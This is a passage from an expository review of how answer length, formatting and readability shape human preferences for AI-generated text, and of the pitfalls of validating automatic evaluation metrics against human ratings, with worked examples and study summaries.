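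Some evidence supports the second explanation. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, on headings, emphasis and similar cues in teaching materials. On average, these cues helped people remember and apply the material, and reduced the mental effort they reported. The participants were learning, not choosing between two answers, so the findings may not carry over to votes. But if bold text helps arena users in the same way, style control takes away credit a model has earned.

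Controlling for length has a similar drawback. An answer may be longer because it covers more, so a model that usually gives complete answers would lose points for them. Dropping length from the regression avoids this but leaves any reward for padding in the ratings.

A randomised experiment could settle whether formatting affects votes when the content is the same. Researchers would prepare a plain and a formatted version of one answer, with identical words, and randomly choose which one competes against another model's answer. Any consistent difference in win rate would have to come from the formatting. Two years after LMSYS wrote of running randomised trials, Zilinskas and colleagues still call for an experiment of this kind. The studies in which researchers told models to write assertively or use bullet points don't meet this standard, because changing the instruction also changes the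 content.

If such an experiment compared the two versions directly and the true win rate for the formatted one were 54.3%, it would need about 1,000 independent votes without ties for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At 52.6%, it would need nearly 3,000. An arena could easily collect that many, but most studies with paid annotators or experts are far smaller. The experiment could also test a prediction derived by Zilinskas and colleagues. If bold text works by pointing readers to the main points, adding it should change votes more after a single exchange than later in a conversation.

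Votes alone would still not separate the first explanation from the second. The researchers would have to ask raters about completeness and accuracy, and also measure how long people take to find a particular fact in each version. If people found the fact faster in the formatted version but rated the two versions equally complete, their preference for the formatted one would reflect a real convenience.

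## When readers prefer shorter or easier text

Longer answers had an advantage in both Chatbot Arena and Compar:IA. But general practitioners who rated summaries of patient records disliked superfluous detail, and TREC assessors at first strongly preferred a system whose reports were about 150 words shorter than its rival's. Crowdworkers also often gave conciseness as the reason for their choice. These findings need not conflict, because a longer text may contain more facts or state the same facts in more words, and most studies of length don't record which.

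### Word count, relevant facts and facts per word

Suppose someone asks whether they can take a bicycle on a local train, and three systems reply (the railway and its rules are invented):

- **A:** Yes, except before 9:30 on weekdays.
- **B:** Yes, except before 9:30 on weekdays. You need to book a space, which is free, and the bike goes in the last carriage.
- **C:** Yes, you can certainly bring your bicycle along with you on the train, except that bicycles are not permitted before 9:30 on weekdays.

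| Reply | Words | Relevant facts | Facts per ten words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 3.3 |
| B | 23 | 5 | 2.2 |
| C | 23 | 2 | 0.9 |

Most people planning the trip would choose B over A, because B tells them they have to book. Most would also choose A over C, which is longer but contains nothing that A doesn't. B and C are the same length, so length can't predict both choices. Facts per word can't either, since A has the highest ratio and most people would still choose B over it.

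A simple model captures the trade-off:

log odds that the longer reply wins = a × (extra relevant facts) − c × (extra words)

Here a is how much the reader values each fact and c is how much the reader minds reading each word. If a is 0.4 and c is 0.01, B's three extra facts and 17 extra words give 1.2 − 0.17 = 1.03, or a 74% chance of beating A. C has the same 17 extra words and no extra facts, so its chance is 46%. For a reader hurrying along the platform, c might be 0.08, which lowers B's chance against A to 46%. Real readers don't weigh facts and words this precisely, but the model shows why the results of a length study depend on its texts as well as its readers. People will appear to prefer length if the longer texts add facts, as B does, and brevity if they add only words, as C does.

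### Human studies of verbosity

The older studies mostly found a modest preference for longer answers. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) analyses HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices between pairs of answers, and finds that people tended to pick the longer one. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual study that capped answers at 300 words, people slightly favoured longer answers. This preference grew with the difference in length, but weakened once the difference passed 100 words. The researchers suspect that models of the time, which were weak in some languages, produced gibberish in some of the longest answers, which would have added words but no facts.

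More recent data show the same tendency. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), an answer one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more rating points, after adjustment for the prompt, the model and the answer's position. The figure for lists and headings was 1.93. Later in the conversations, when participants rated two answers from the same model, the figure for length was only 1.84. Two answers from one model may differ less in what they cover, which would make length a weaker indicator of coverage.

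*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), the largest recent dataset on long answers, combines 1.3 million human preferences from existing collections. Its main analysis estimates how nine automatically scored qualities relate to people's choices in a sample of 5,074 comparisons. Word count isn't one of the nine, so we can learn little from it about length itself, but two of the qualities are close to the quantities in the bicycle example. Completeness had a weight of 0.41, and conciseness, measured by lexical density (roughly, the share of words that carry content), had a weight of 0.17. Readers therefore seem to have rewarded answers both for covering more and for using fewer empty words.

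These weights are rough. Relevance has a weight of −0.31, which is hard to believe as a direct effect and suggests that the nine scores overlap. The sample is also about 70% votes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where people mostly judged human-written answers.

### Desirability and information mass

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to separate length from content. It proposes that the quality an evaluator sees in an answer is roughly the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. In this account, length affects preferences mainly by adding information.

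They measured information mass by conditional entropy, which is high when an answer is hard to predict from the instruction alone. Then they had GPT-4 answer the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. GPT-4 also judged the answers, so these tests show what a 2023 model preferred. The paper's only evidence about people comes from a separate study.

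The first test changed desirability while keeping information mass about the same. Repeating an answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below the 50% expected of an unaltered answer. Answers that were illogical, self-contradictory, toxic or full of broad, unrelated detail did much worse. The second test changed the amount of information, and the judge preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones and ordinary ones to concise ones.

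Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer the same instructions within five ranges of length. The win rates are against the usual reference answers, which averaged 364 words:

| Length requested | Average words | Average entropy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 words | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 words | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 words | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 words | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
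| 800–1,000 words | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

The longest answers had the most information but won less often than those about 200 words shorter. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to lower desirability, such as poorer consistency. From the first row to the last, the word count grows more than sixfold while entropy rises by about a quarter. This suggests diminishing returns from added length, although entropy isn't a count of facts, so the ratio doesn't measure facts per word.

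The split is useful, and *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) adopts it in a study of reward models, which learn from human preferences to score text. But it is hard to refute, because a longer answer's win can be explained by information and its loss by desirability. Entropy also doesn't distinguish a relevant fact from an irrelevant or false one. Adding "The conductor's name is Maurice" to reply B would probably raise its entropy without helping a reader who has a bicycle.

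### Comparisons with length matched or reversed

For their human study, Hu and colleagues recruited 25 people who worked in the technology industry and knew about language models. The participants compared GPT-4's answers first with the usual references and then with references in the same 200-word length range.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human win rate, usual reference | Human win rate, length-matched reference |
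|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% |

Matching the length removed about half of the detailed answers' advantage over an even split, so concise answers still lost most of the time. One reason may be that the matching was coarse, since a 30-word answer and a 190-word answer fall in the same range. Other models didn't show the same gain for concise answers. Their win rate rose from 5.7% to 7.2% with Llama 3 70B and fell slightly with Qwen1.5 72B.

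Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, come closer to the comparison between B and C. They took short human descriptions of photographs, such as "There are three girls playing a video game together," and had GPT-4o-mini write two longer versions of each. One was a wordier paraphrase that added no information. The other combined details from five people's descriptions of the same photograph, such as that the girls were sitting side by side and using a Nintendo Wii.

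Thirty participants saw a photograph with two descriptions and chose the one they preferred. When the two longer versions were about the same length, participants clearly favoured the one with more detail (p < 0.001). They also preferred it to the short original in an analysis that controlled for length. The instructions warned participants about length, which may have made them less willing than ordinary raters to reward padding. They could also see the photograph, which made details quick to check.

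The same study shows that shorter text can be just as informative. When Kapur and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be as concise as possible, its descriptions became shorter but slightly better at identifying the right photograph among 5,000 in an automatic test. Descriptions written to a 200-character limit were less specific than those written under the concision instruction, even at the same length. The model apparently chose details better without a fixed limit.

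Legal work is a harder case because the extra words may be necessary. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write outputs for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Lawyers comparing two outputs chose the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time, but that output also tended to be longer. They therefore regenerated the weaker output in 300 pairs to reverse which one was longer, and had returning lawyers judge the new pairs.

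They estimate that about 66% of the better outputs' advantage over chance was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps the better output as much as being shorter hurts it. If the 300 pairs resembled the full set, length would account for about 11 of the 16.9 percentage points above 50%. By the same arithmetic, lawyers would choose the better output slightly less than half the time when it was shorter.

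Yang and colleagues warn against treating all of this as bias, because careful legal work often has to cover exceptions and competing interpretations. The regenerated outputs may also have gained relevant points along with words. Counting those points in both versions would show how much of the 66% was due to length alone.

### Readability formulas

A short text can still be hard to follow, so ease of reading must be measured separately from length. The most common measure, the Flesch–Kincaid grade, depends only on words per sentence and syllables per word.

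Putting a report's sentences in random order would not change its grade, even if nobody could follow the result. The formula also gives no credit for a heading that helps a reader find the right paragraph, or for an opening sentence that answers the question. A short technical word such as "tort" counts as easier than "banana". Splitting every 35-word sentence in half lowers the grade by 6.8, whether or not the new sentences make the argument clearer.

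Lists cause a more practical problem. The Suez Canal list at the beginning has 31 words and no full stops. Software that treats it as one sentence will score it about ten grades higher than software that counts each line as a sentence. An analyst comparing a formatted answer with a plain one could easily be measuring this difference.

These limits may help explain why the grade had almost no association with votes in Compar:IA. Kapur and colleagues also found that the grade didn't predict which image descriptions people preferred, although such short descriptions can't differ much in organisation.

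### Scientific passages before and after rewriting

In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) asked readers directly about clarity. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo improve passages from 2022 papers on language processing, using prompts that researchers commonly use for their own writing. The model is long out of date, but it was the most widely used when authors wrote most of the later papers in the study. Twenty researchers in the field compared 200 originals with their rewrites, with two judging each pair.

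On a scale where 2 is a strong preference for the rewritten version and −2 a strong preference for the original, the averages were:

| Quality | Average preference | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Excitement | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Authenticity | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Readers' preference for the rewritten versions was strongest for clarity, while the result for trustworthiness just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Readers still preferred the original in a substantial share of pairs. Readers found the rewritten versions clearer even though these tended to have longer words, which would raise their Flesch–Kincaid grade if sentence length stayed the same.

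The experiment did not hold content constant. Some prompts told the model only to improve or polish the text, and it often removed references. Miletić and Falk discarded noisy pairs by hand but describe no fact-by-fact comparison of the two versions. A paragraph without citations may well be smoother to read, but a researcher learns less from it about where the claims came from. One of the two statements used to measure clarity was "I read this text smoothly and fluently", and a reader could agree with it without noticing that a reference was missing. The result is good evidence that these readers found the rewritten passages easier to read, but little evidence about whether they learned as much from them.

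### Audio descriptions of lectures

Professional guidelines can also call for more or less brevity than an audience wants. Audio description is spoken narration of what appears on screen, for people who can't see it. In recorded lectures, it has to fit into the lecturer's pauses. Psychias and Gao (2026), in *AD4EDU*, found that half of the available pauses in the recordings they studied lasted half a second or less. Their 45-rule standard, drawn partly from existing accessibility guidelines, penalises descriptions that are too long for the pause.

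Four blind and low-vision raters each compared 400 pairs of descriptions. In 250 of the pairs, the descriptions differed on only one kind of rule, such as length or how they explained what the lecturer was pointing at. A language model applying the standard agreed with the raters on 89.1% of their decided choices about pointing, but on only 16.5% (16 of 97) of those about length. In nearly all of the other 81, the raters preferred the longer description, which the standard marked down.

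Psychias and Gao describe these pairs as factually equivalent. If they were, the raters liked extra wording even when it added no facts, which the simple model above doesn't allow for. A fuller sentence may be easier to understand by ear than a clipped one. But the raters heard each description on its own, so the longer ones never overlapped with the lecturer's speech. They might have preferred shorter descriptions in a real lecture. The 97 choices also came from only four people, whose agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.14), so the result justifies testing the length rule with more listeners but not yet dropping it.

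### Reading time, expertise, task and stakes

Extra words do little harm when people can skip them. In a small study of health questions, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants who received longer answers more often reported scanning them for relevant information, but still tended to say they valued the length. Listeners can't skim as easily. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared ratings of the same responses as text and as audio. Longer responses got higher ratings in both formats, but the association was about 40% stronger for text. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), people judged whether a system's answer was correct. Longer explanations helped them more than concise ones did on screen, but less when spoken.

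The evidence on expertise is weaker. General practitioners marked summaries down for superfluous detail, while the lawyers' choices leaned towards longer documents, so expertise doesn't consistently lead readers to prefer shorter or longer text. The task may explain the difference, since the doctors needed a quick summary and the lawyers needed a thorough document. None of these studies gave novices and experts the same pairs of texts, which would test the effect of expertise directly.

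The task affects how long an answer should be. The annotation guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) define verbosity relative to the request, so two responses of the same length can get different scores. A plain "yes" is succinct if the user asked a yes-or-no question, and adding an explanation makes it verbose. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Juneja and colleagues in which people preferred simple explanations for simple events and more complex ones only when the event required it. Consistent with this, the association between length and ratings in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* was stronger for longer prompts and for conversations about controversial topics.

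Even for one task, the right length can depend on the user's situation. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes earlier research in which a wordy restaurant recommendation made people more comfortable with their decision when they were dining with friends, but not when dining alone.

People don't necessarily get better at noticing whether a text includes the right facts when the stakes are high, even though those facts matter more. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred responses to clinical cases were systematically longer, but that responses with higher preference ratings tended to score lower on safety-critical criteria.

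Shorter answers risk leaving out information that readers need. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested what models omit when they have a stored note that the user likes short answers. With such a note, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median answer shrank from 478 words to 84. The share of optional items it included fell from 45% to 23%, and the share of items critical to the user's decision fell from 88% to 70%. The short answers contained several times as many critical items per word, so they would score well on that measure. But a user who was happy with a short answer would have no way of knowing that a critical item was missing.

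## Validating a metric against human preference

If people rate a short answer highly despite a critical omission, a coverage metric that scores it low will appear wrong. Researchers test metrics against human judgments anyway, because they need some outside standard and people's opinions are the obvious one. But the result depends heavily on what the raters were asked to judge and which texts they saw.

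### Correlation and pairwise agreement

In a typical validation study, researchers collect texts that several systems wrote for the same requests, have people rate them, and compute the metric's score for each text. They then measure how well the scores agree with the ratings. The ratings are often holistic. For example, *AutoMetrics* (2025) describes a way to generate new metrics automatically and checks those metrics against ratings of how helpful a chatbot's reply was, among other judgments.

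Agreement between a metric's scores and human scores is usually measured by correlation. The Pearson correlation is 1 when the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) gives correlations from about 0.4, for metrics that compare the words of summaries, to more than 0.9, for metrics trained on human ratings and applied to translation between languages with plenty of data.

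Researchers can group the scores in two main ways:

- **By system:** average each system's metric scores and its ratings over all requests, then correlate the two sets of averages.
- **By text:** for each request, correlate the metric scores and ratings of the texts written for it, then average these correlations over all requests.

System-level correlation with human scores shows whether a metric can rank systems, and text-level correlation shows whether it can identify the better answers to one request. A metric can have a high correlation at one level and a low one at the other. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that, for translation into English, BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference, correlated with human scores above 0.9 at the system level but below 0.5 at the text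 level.

Some studies instead pool every text from every request into a single correlation, which can credit a metric that cannot distinguish between texts written for the same request. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, tested 26 metrics on German translations of English sentences. One metric, deliberately made inadequate, used only the English sentence, so it gave every translation of that sentence the same score. It still ranked 13th in the pooled correlation, ahead of BLEU, presumably because its scores reflected how hard each sentence was to translate. It scored zero in the correlation by text.

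Researchers can also compare systems in pairs and count how often the metric picks the same winner as people do. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, favour this measure because most people use metrics to choose between two systems. They also found that relying on BLEU alone had held back better translation models and led to bad deployment decisions.

Metrics have the most trouble ranking systems that are close in quality. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, looked only at pairs of systems whose scores differ by as little as they usually do in practice. On those pairs, their best estimate of the correlation between human judgments and ROUGE, a word-overlap metric for summaries, was near zero. Liu and colleagues sorted the 66 possible pairs among 12 systems into six groups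 of 11 by the gap in coverage. ROUGE-1, the version that counts single words, ordered only 6 of the 11 closest pairs correctly, but it ordered every pair correctly in the four groups with the widest gaps. A metric that correlates highly with human judgments across a mixed set of systems may therefore be of little use to a developer comparing two good ones.

### A perfect coverage metric in three samples

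Even a flawless metric can do badly in such a test. Let C be a text's coverage and S the quality of its presentation, both standardised, which means rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose that raters' overall preference P follows this rule:

P = 0.4C + 0.6S + noise

The noise has a variance of 0.48 and is unrelated to C and S. The weights are illustrative and don't come from any study. They make the arithmetic easy because, if C and S are also unrelated to each other, the variance of P is 0.4² + 0.6² + 0.48 = 1.

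A perfect coverage metric outputs C itself. An imaginary rival ignores the facts and outputs S. If r is the correlation between C and S among the texts in the test, the two metrics correlate with preference as follows:

coverage metric: (0.4 + 0.6r) / √(1 + 0.48r)

presentation metric: (0.6 + 0.4r) / √(1 + 0.48r)

The 0.48 under the root is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, and only happens to equal the variance of the noise. Three values of r give:

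| Correlation between coverage and presentation | Perfect coverage metric | Presentation metric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| −0.5 | 0.11 | 0.46 |

The coverage metric makes no mistakes and the raters follow the same rule in every row, so only the sample of texts differs. A correlation (r) of 0.5 between structure and coverage could arise if the stronger systems in the test were better at everything. A correlation of −0.5 could arise if some systems wrote dense, complete reports while others wrote readable, thin ones. If r fell below about −0.67, the perfect coverage metric would correlate negatively with preference.

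The presentation metric has the highest correlation in every row, so a researcher who selected a metric by correlation would choose one that does not measure factual coverage. Collecting more ratings would not change that choice. Even if averaging over many raters removed all the noise, the correlations in the first row would rise to 0.55 and 0.83, and the presentation metric's would still be higher.

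The results also depend on how much the texts differ in coverage. If they differed half as much, the first row would become 0.21 for the coverage metric and 0.64 for the presentation metric. A coverage metric can therefore appear to get worse as systems improve, because nearly all of them include the main facts.

Another of the dud translation metrics that Dilanni and Deutsch tested is close to the presentation metric. It takes only the translation as input, so it can't check whether the meaning is right, and they suspect that it mostly measures fluency and style. Three standard validation statistics ranked it 11th, 10th and 6th of the 26 metrics. The human scores came from annotators who marked individual errors, so such a metric can rank well even when nobody asks for an overall preference. They propose a different statistic, which gives more weight to large differences between translations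 of the same sentence and ranks the dud 16th.

### A sample built to separate style from content

Real samples differ about as much as the invented ones. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, studied systems that rewrite a sentence in another style, such as a more formal one, while keeping the rest of its content. In five existing datasets, the correlation between people's ratings of style change and of content preservation ranged from −0.34 to 0.71.

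They then built a test set of 500 samples that separates changes in style from changes in content. Each source sentence has two rewrites. One changes the style greatly but keeps the content, while the other stays close to the original wording but contains an error. In one of the erroneous rewrites, the president of China has lunch with the Brazilian first lady instead of the Brazilian president.

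The usual metrics compare the rewrite with the source sentence. Their average correlations with human ratings of content preservation were:

| Metric | Outputs of real systems | Purpose-built test set |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| BERTScore, which compares words by meaning | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3, prompted to judge content preservation | 0.64 | 0.82 |

BERTScore had the highest average on real outputs but nearly failed on the new test set. Pauli and colleagues suspect that successful rewrites in the older data happened to resemble their sources. If so, BLEU could do well there by measuring resemblance, just as the presentation metric does better when coverage and presentation rise together.

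The new test set was meant to defeat similarity metrics, so −0.17 doesn't show how BLEU performs in everyday use. But it suggests that 0.57 would not reliably predict BLEU's performance on a system that rewrites more boldly.

### Pairs that tie on coverage

Counting pairwise agreement runs into the same trouble. Suppose that raters choose a winner in each of 100 pairs, that both texts cover the same facts in 40 of them, and that a perfect coverage metric matches the raters in 80% of the other 60. It has no basis for choosing in the 40 ties, so it guesses and gets half of them right. Its agreement is

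0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68

or 68%. Of the 32 disagreements, 12 are pairs in which raters preferred the less complete text, and 20 are wrong guesses about pairs in which coverage was equal. None of them is an error in measuring coverage. A metric that looked only at formatting and matched raters in 70% of pairs would still come out ahead.

The result also depends on how the researcher treats ties. Leaving them out would raise agreement to 80%, and counting them all as failures would lower it to 48%. In Search Arena, this choice explains why nugget scores agree with votes 69.5% of the time by one count and 53.6% by another.

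*Ties Matter* (2023) treats a tie as a third possible outcome, which a metric can predict correctly or incorrectly. This is fairer when raters can also call a tie, but it can still penalize a coverage metric if they are judging overall preference. A rater who finds two answers equally complete but one easier to read will pick the readable one, and a coverage metric that correctly scores the two as tied will still be marked wrong.

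### Four ways to rate the same summaries

The comparison of human judgments by Liu and colleagues shows how far the choice of question can change the outcome. They took summaries of 100 news articles by 12 systems and had crowdworkers rate them from 1 to 5 in three separate tasks, with three people rating each summary in each task:

- **Without the article:** raters imagined that the text summarised a longer news article and said how good they thought it was.
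- **With the article:** raters judged how well the summary captured all and only the important points.
- **With the reference:** raters judged how similar the summary's information was to that of a reference summary.

The fourth judgment was coverage of Atomic Content Units, normalised for length. If raters who had the article used it to check for missing facts, their ratings should follow coverage more closely than they follow the ratings of people who couldn't check anything. Instead, they had these correlations:

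| Ratings with the article, compared with | By system | By text |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings without the article | 0.926 | 0.526 |
| Summary length | 0.875 | 0.545 |
| Similarity to the reference | −0.247 | 0.070 |
| Normalised coverage | −0.093 | 0.075 |

Raters gave much the same verdicts whether or not they had the article, and they favoured longer summaries in both cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that raters may judge summaries by general preferences that have little to do with the article.

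A more charitable explanation is that checking the article gave raters little reason to change their minds, because the amount of detail in a summary is visible without it and the systems may rarely have invented facts or chosen trivial ones. A small follow-up makes this less convincing as a full explanation. For four raters who had each judged about 20 articles, a person's ratings made with the article had an average correlation of 0.404 with their own ratings made without it, but only 0.188 with other people's ratings of the same summaries made with the article.

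The protocols also give different results for the metrics. Measured against normalised coverage, ROUGE-1 had a Kendall's tau of 0.636, meaning it put 54 of the 66 pairs of systems in the right order. Measured against the ratings with the article, its tau was −0.212, or 26 of 66 pairs. Someone who had only the second result would conclude that ROUGE-1 orders systems slightly worse than chance.

### The number of systems and the length penalty

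There are only 12 systems, and even if they were a random sample, the 95% interval around the correlation of −0.093 with coverage would run from about −0.63 to 0.51, so it allows for a fairly strong relation in either direction. The interval around the 0.926 correlation between ratings with and without the article would run from about 0.75 to 0.98, so their similarity is far more certain. The systems also aren't fully independent, since several build on BART, another of the 12. The low correlation by text (0.075) is better evidence that the ratings had little to do with normalised coverage, because it draws on 1,200 summaries.

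The length penalty matters more. Liu and colleagues used the normalised score because raters had to judge whether a summary contained all the important points and only those. Across their published averages for the 12 systems, raw coverage without the penalty correlates with length at about 0.76, compared with −0.296 for the normalised score.

The ratings with the article had a correlation of 0.875 with length. Raw coverage also correlated strongly with length, so the correlation between the ratings and raw coverage must be at least about 0.35. This bound is approximate because the published averages cover more articles than the ratings do. The study supports the claim that raters did not reward covering facts concisely, but not the broader claim that preference was unrelated to how many facts a summary contained.

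Even the result for normalised coverage partly reflects the sample, as in the last row of the invented example. The systems with better normalised coverage tended to write shorter summaries, and raters liked longer ones. Controlling for length changes the correlation between the ratings and normalised coverage from −0.093 to about 0.36, though with 12 systems that could also be chance.

The length penalty can reverse the verdict on a metric too. These are values of Kendall's tau by system:

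| Metric | Ratings with the article | Normalised coverage | Raw coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | −0.212 | 0.636 | 0.788 |
| BERTScore | −0.182 | 0.485 | 0.515 |
| Lite³Pyramid | 0.667 | 0.121 | 0.849 |

Lite³Pyramid automates an older form of coverage scoring. It looks much better than ROUGE-1 in the first column, much worse in the second and slightly better in the third. The last column uses versions of the metrics that measure recall, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others.

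### Coverage of a reference that raters disliked

Both coverage scores also depend on the reference summaries, which the raters did not think much of. In a second comparison, Liu and colleagues included the references themselves, along with summaries by GPT-3 (the 2022 version text-davinci-002, long since replaced):

| Summary | Rating without the article | Rating with the article | Raw coverage | Average words |
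|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 0.268 | 69.5 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 0.367 | 69.5 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 0.429 | 66.4 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 0.295 | 61.6 |
| Reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | 54.9 |

GPT-3 had the lowest coverage and the highest ratings. Its summaries had the same average length as BART's but got higher ratings, so length can't fully explain the ratings. For one article, GPT-3's summary contained a third of the reference's facts and BRIO's contained 77%, yet raters who had the article gave GPT-3's summary 4.00 and BRIO's 3.33.

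The facts were missing only by the reference's standard, so what looks like a failure to notice missing facts may not be one. BART and BRIO were trained on references from the same dataset and could learn what these usually include, while GPT-3 was given only an instruction. GPT-3 may have chosen different facts that were just as important. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the reference may not be the true standard of what matters in an article. To test this, someone would have to list the important facts from the article itself and score all the summaries against that list.

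Their recommendation holds whichever side is right about the references. A metric that compares a text with a reference should be validated against human judgments that make the same comparison. Otherwise, a low correlation may show only that raters disliked the reference.

### Twelve metrics and the longer answer

Xu and colleagues ran a similar test on answers to questions, using pairwise choices instead of ratings. They compiled 3,478 comparisons of overall quality from their own experts and two earlier projects, then checked how often each of 12 metrics ranked the answer people preferred higher. Three of the metrics had been trained on human preferences to do this. The other nine included ROUGE, BERTScore and measures of how well an answer fits its question.

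They also included a baseline that always picks the longer answer. Results for two of the collections were:

| Choice made by | Experts' choices (129 pairs) | WebGPT, two model answers (1,923 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 68% | 57% |
| Best of the nine other metrics | 63% | 54% |
| Best metric trained on preferences | 69% | 61% |
| Another person | 80% | 73% |

Word count predicted preferences better than every metric that hadn't been trained on them. The experts compared only 129 pairs, too few to distinguish 68% from 63% with any confidence, but the larger WebGPT collection shows the same pattern. Length isn't reliable either. In another set of WebGPT comparisons, between human and model answers, people judged the shorter answer more coherent 62% of the time. In a third collection, always choosing the human-written answer over the model's matched 81% of overall preferences, while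 no metric exceeded 63%.

*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022) found much the same in dialogue. On one dataset, length combined with perplexity (how unexpected a language model finds the text) correlated better with human ratings than metrics trained for the task. The paper recommends that every validation study compare metrics against such simple measures, which is easy to do. If a metric correlates with preference no better than word count does, that correlation is poor evidence that the metric captures anything about the text's meaning.

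A metric can predict overall preference poorly and still measure the quality it was designed for. QAFactEval, one of 12 metrics tested, uses questions and answers to check whether a text agrees with its source documents. It matched overall preferences 50% and 54% of the time in the two WebGPT sets, which is close to chance. On 149 pairs that people had compared for factuality, it matched their judgments 69% of the time, the highest rate of any metric. The next best reached 65%, well within the margin of error, so QAFactEval's first place is uncertain, but it clearly did better than chance. It was designed to measure something closer to factual accuracy than to coverage.

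The metrics and answers in this test all date from 2023 or earlier, so the accuracies don't apply to current LLM judges.

### Style and factual accuracy validated separately

*Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (Jangra and de Wynter, 2026) applies separate validation to current models. It tests 32 metrics on a task in which a model rewrites one text in the style of another, such as a Wikipedia passage in the style of a product review. In each of ten languages, three annotators rated the rewrites for style, factual accuracy compared with the original text, "leakage" of content from the style example, and usability.

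The LLM judges' rank correlations with these ratings, averaged over the languages, included:

| Judge | Style | Factual accuracy | Leakage | Usability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The three judges look broadly similar in the last column, but the first column shows that two of them hardly agreed with the annotators about style. A developer who used GPT-5.5 to choose a system for its style would be close to choosing at random, and could not tell this from the judge's average of 0.45.

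Averages over languages can mislead in the same way. LaBSE, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, had an average correlation of only 0.07 with style because strongly negative correlations in Frisian and Japanese offset the positive correlations in most languages.

Jangra and de Wynter therefore prefer another test. For each language and quality, they train a small statistical model to predict the human ratings from the metric's scores, then measure its error on texts it hasn't seen:

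metric quality = (error of guessing the average − error using the metric) / (error of guessing the average − error of one annotator)

A value of 0 means the metric does not help predict the consensus, and 1 means it predicts the consensus as well as a typical annotator does. LaBSE scored 0.43 on style, level with a simple count of copied text and higher than every LLM judge. All the metrics combined reached 0.78.

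These scores show that a metric contains information about the ratings, but not that it measures the quality the annotators rated. A count of copied text can predict style ratings without measuring style if the amount of copying happens to correlate with success or failure at the style among the systems tested. Training the prediction separately for each language makes such coincidences easier to exploit. A new system that copies more or less than the old ones could break the correlation, as happened with BLEU on the purpose-built test set.

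The human labels also affected the results. In Bengali, English, French and Korean, between 84% and 94% of the rewrites got the best possible rating for factual accuracy and leakage, so there was little variation to predict and every metric scored low. For usability in Japanese, some metrics scored above 1 because one of the three annotators disagreed so much with the other two that the human benchmark was easy to beat.

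### Construct validity and rater agreement

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the quality its users take it to measure. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, borrow the idea from educational testing, where it is paired with reliability. A reliable test gives similar results when repeated. An English exam that requires knowledge of chemistry can be very reliable, since people who know no chemistry will do badly every time, but its marks are not a valid measure of their English.

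Reliability limits how well a metric can do in a validation study. The highest possible correlation between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. In the invented example where coverage and presentation are unrelated, 52% of the variation in preference is systematic and the rest is noise. Even a metric that reproduced the systematic part exactly would correlate with preference at only √0.52, or 0.72. Researchers therefore have good reason to want raters who agree with one another.

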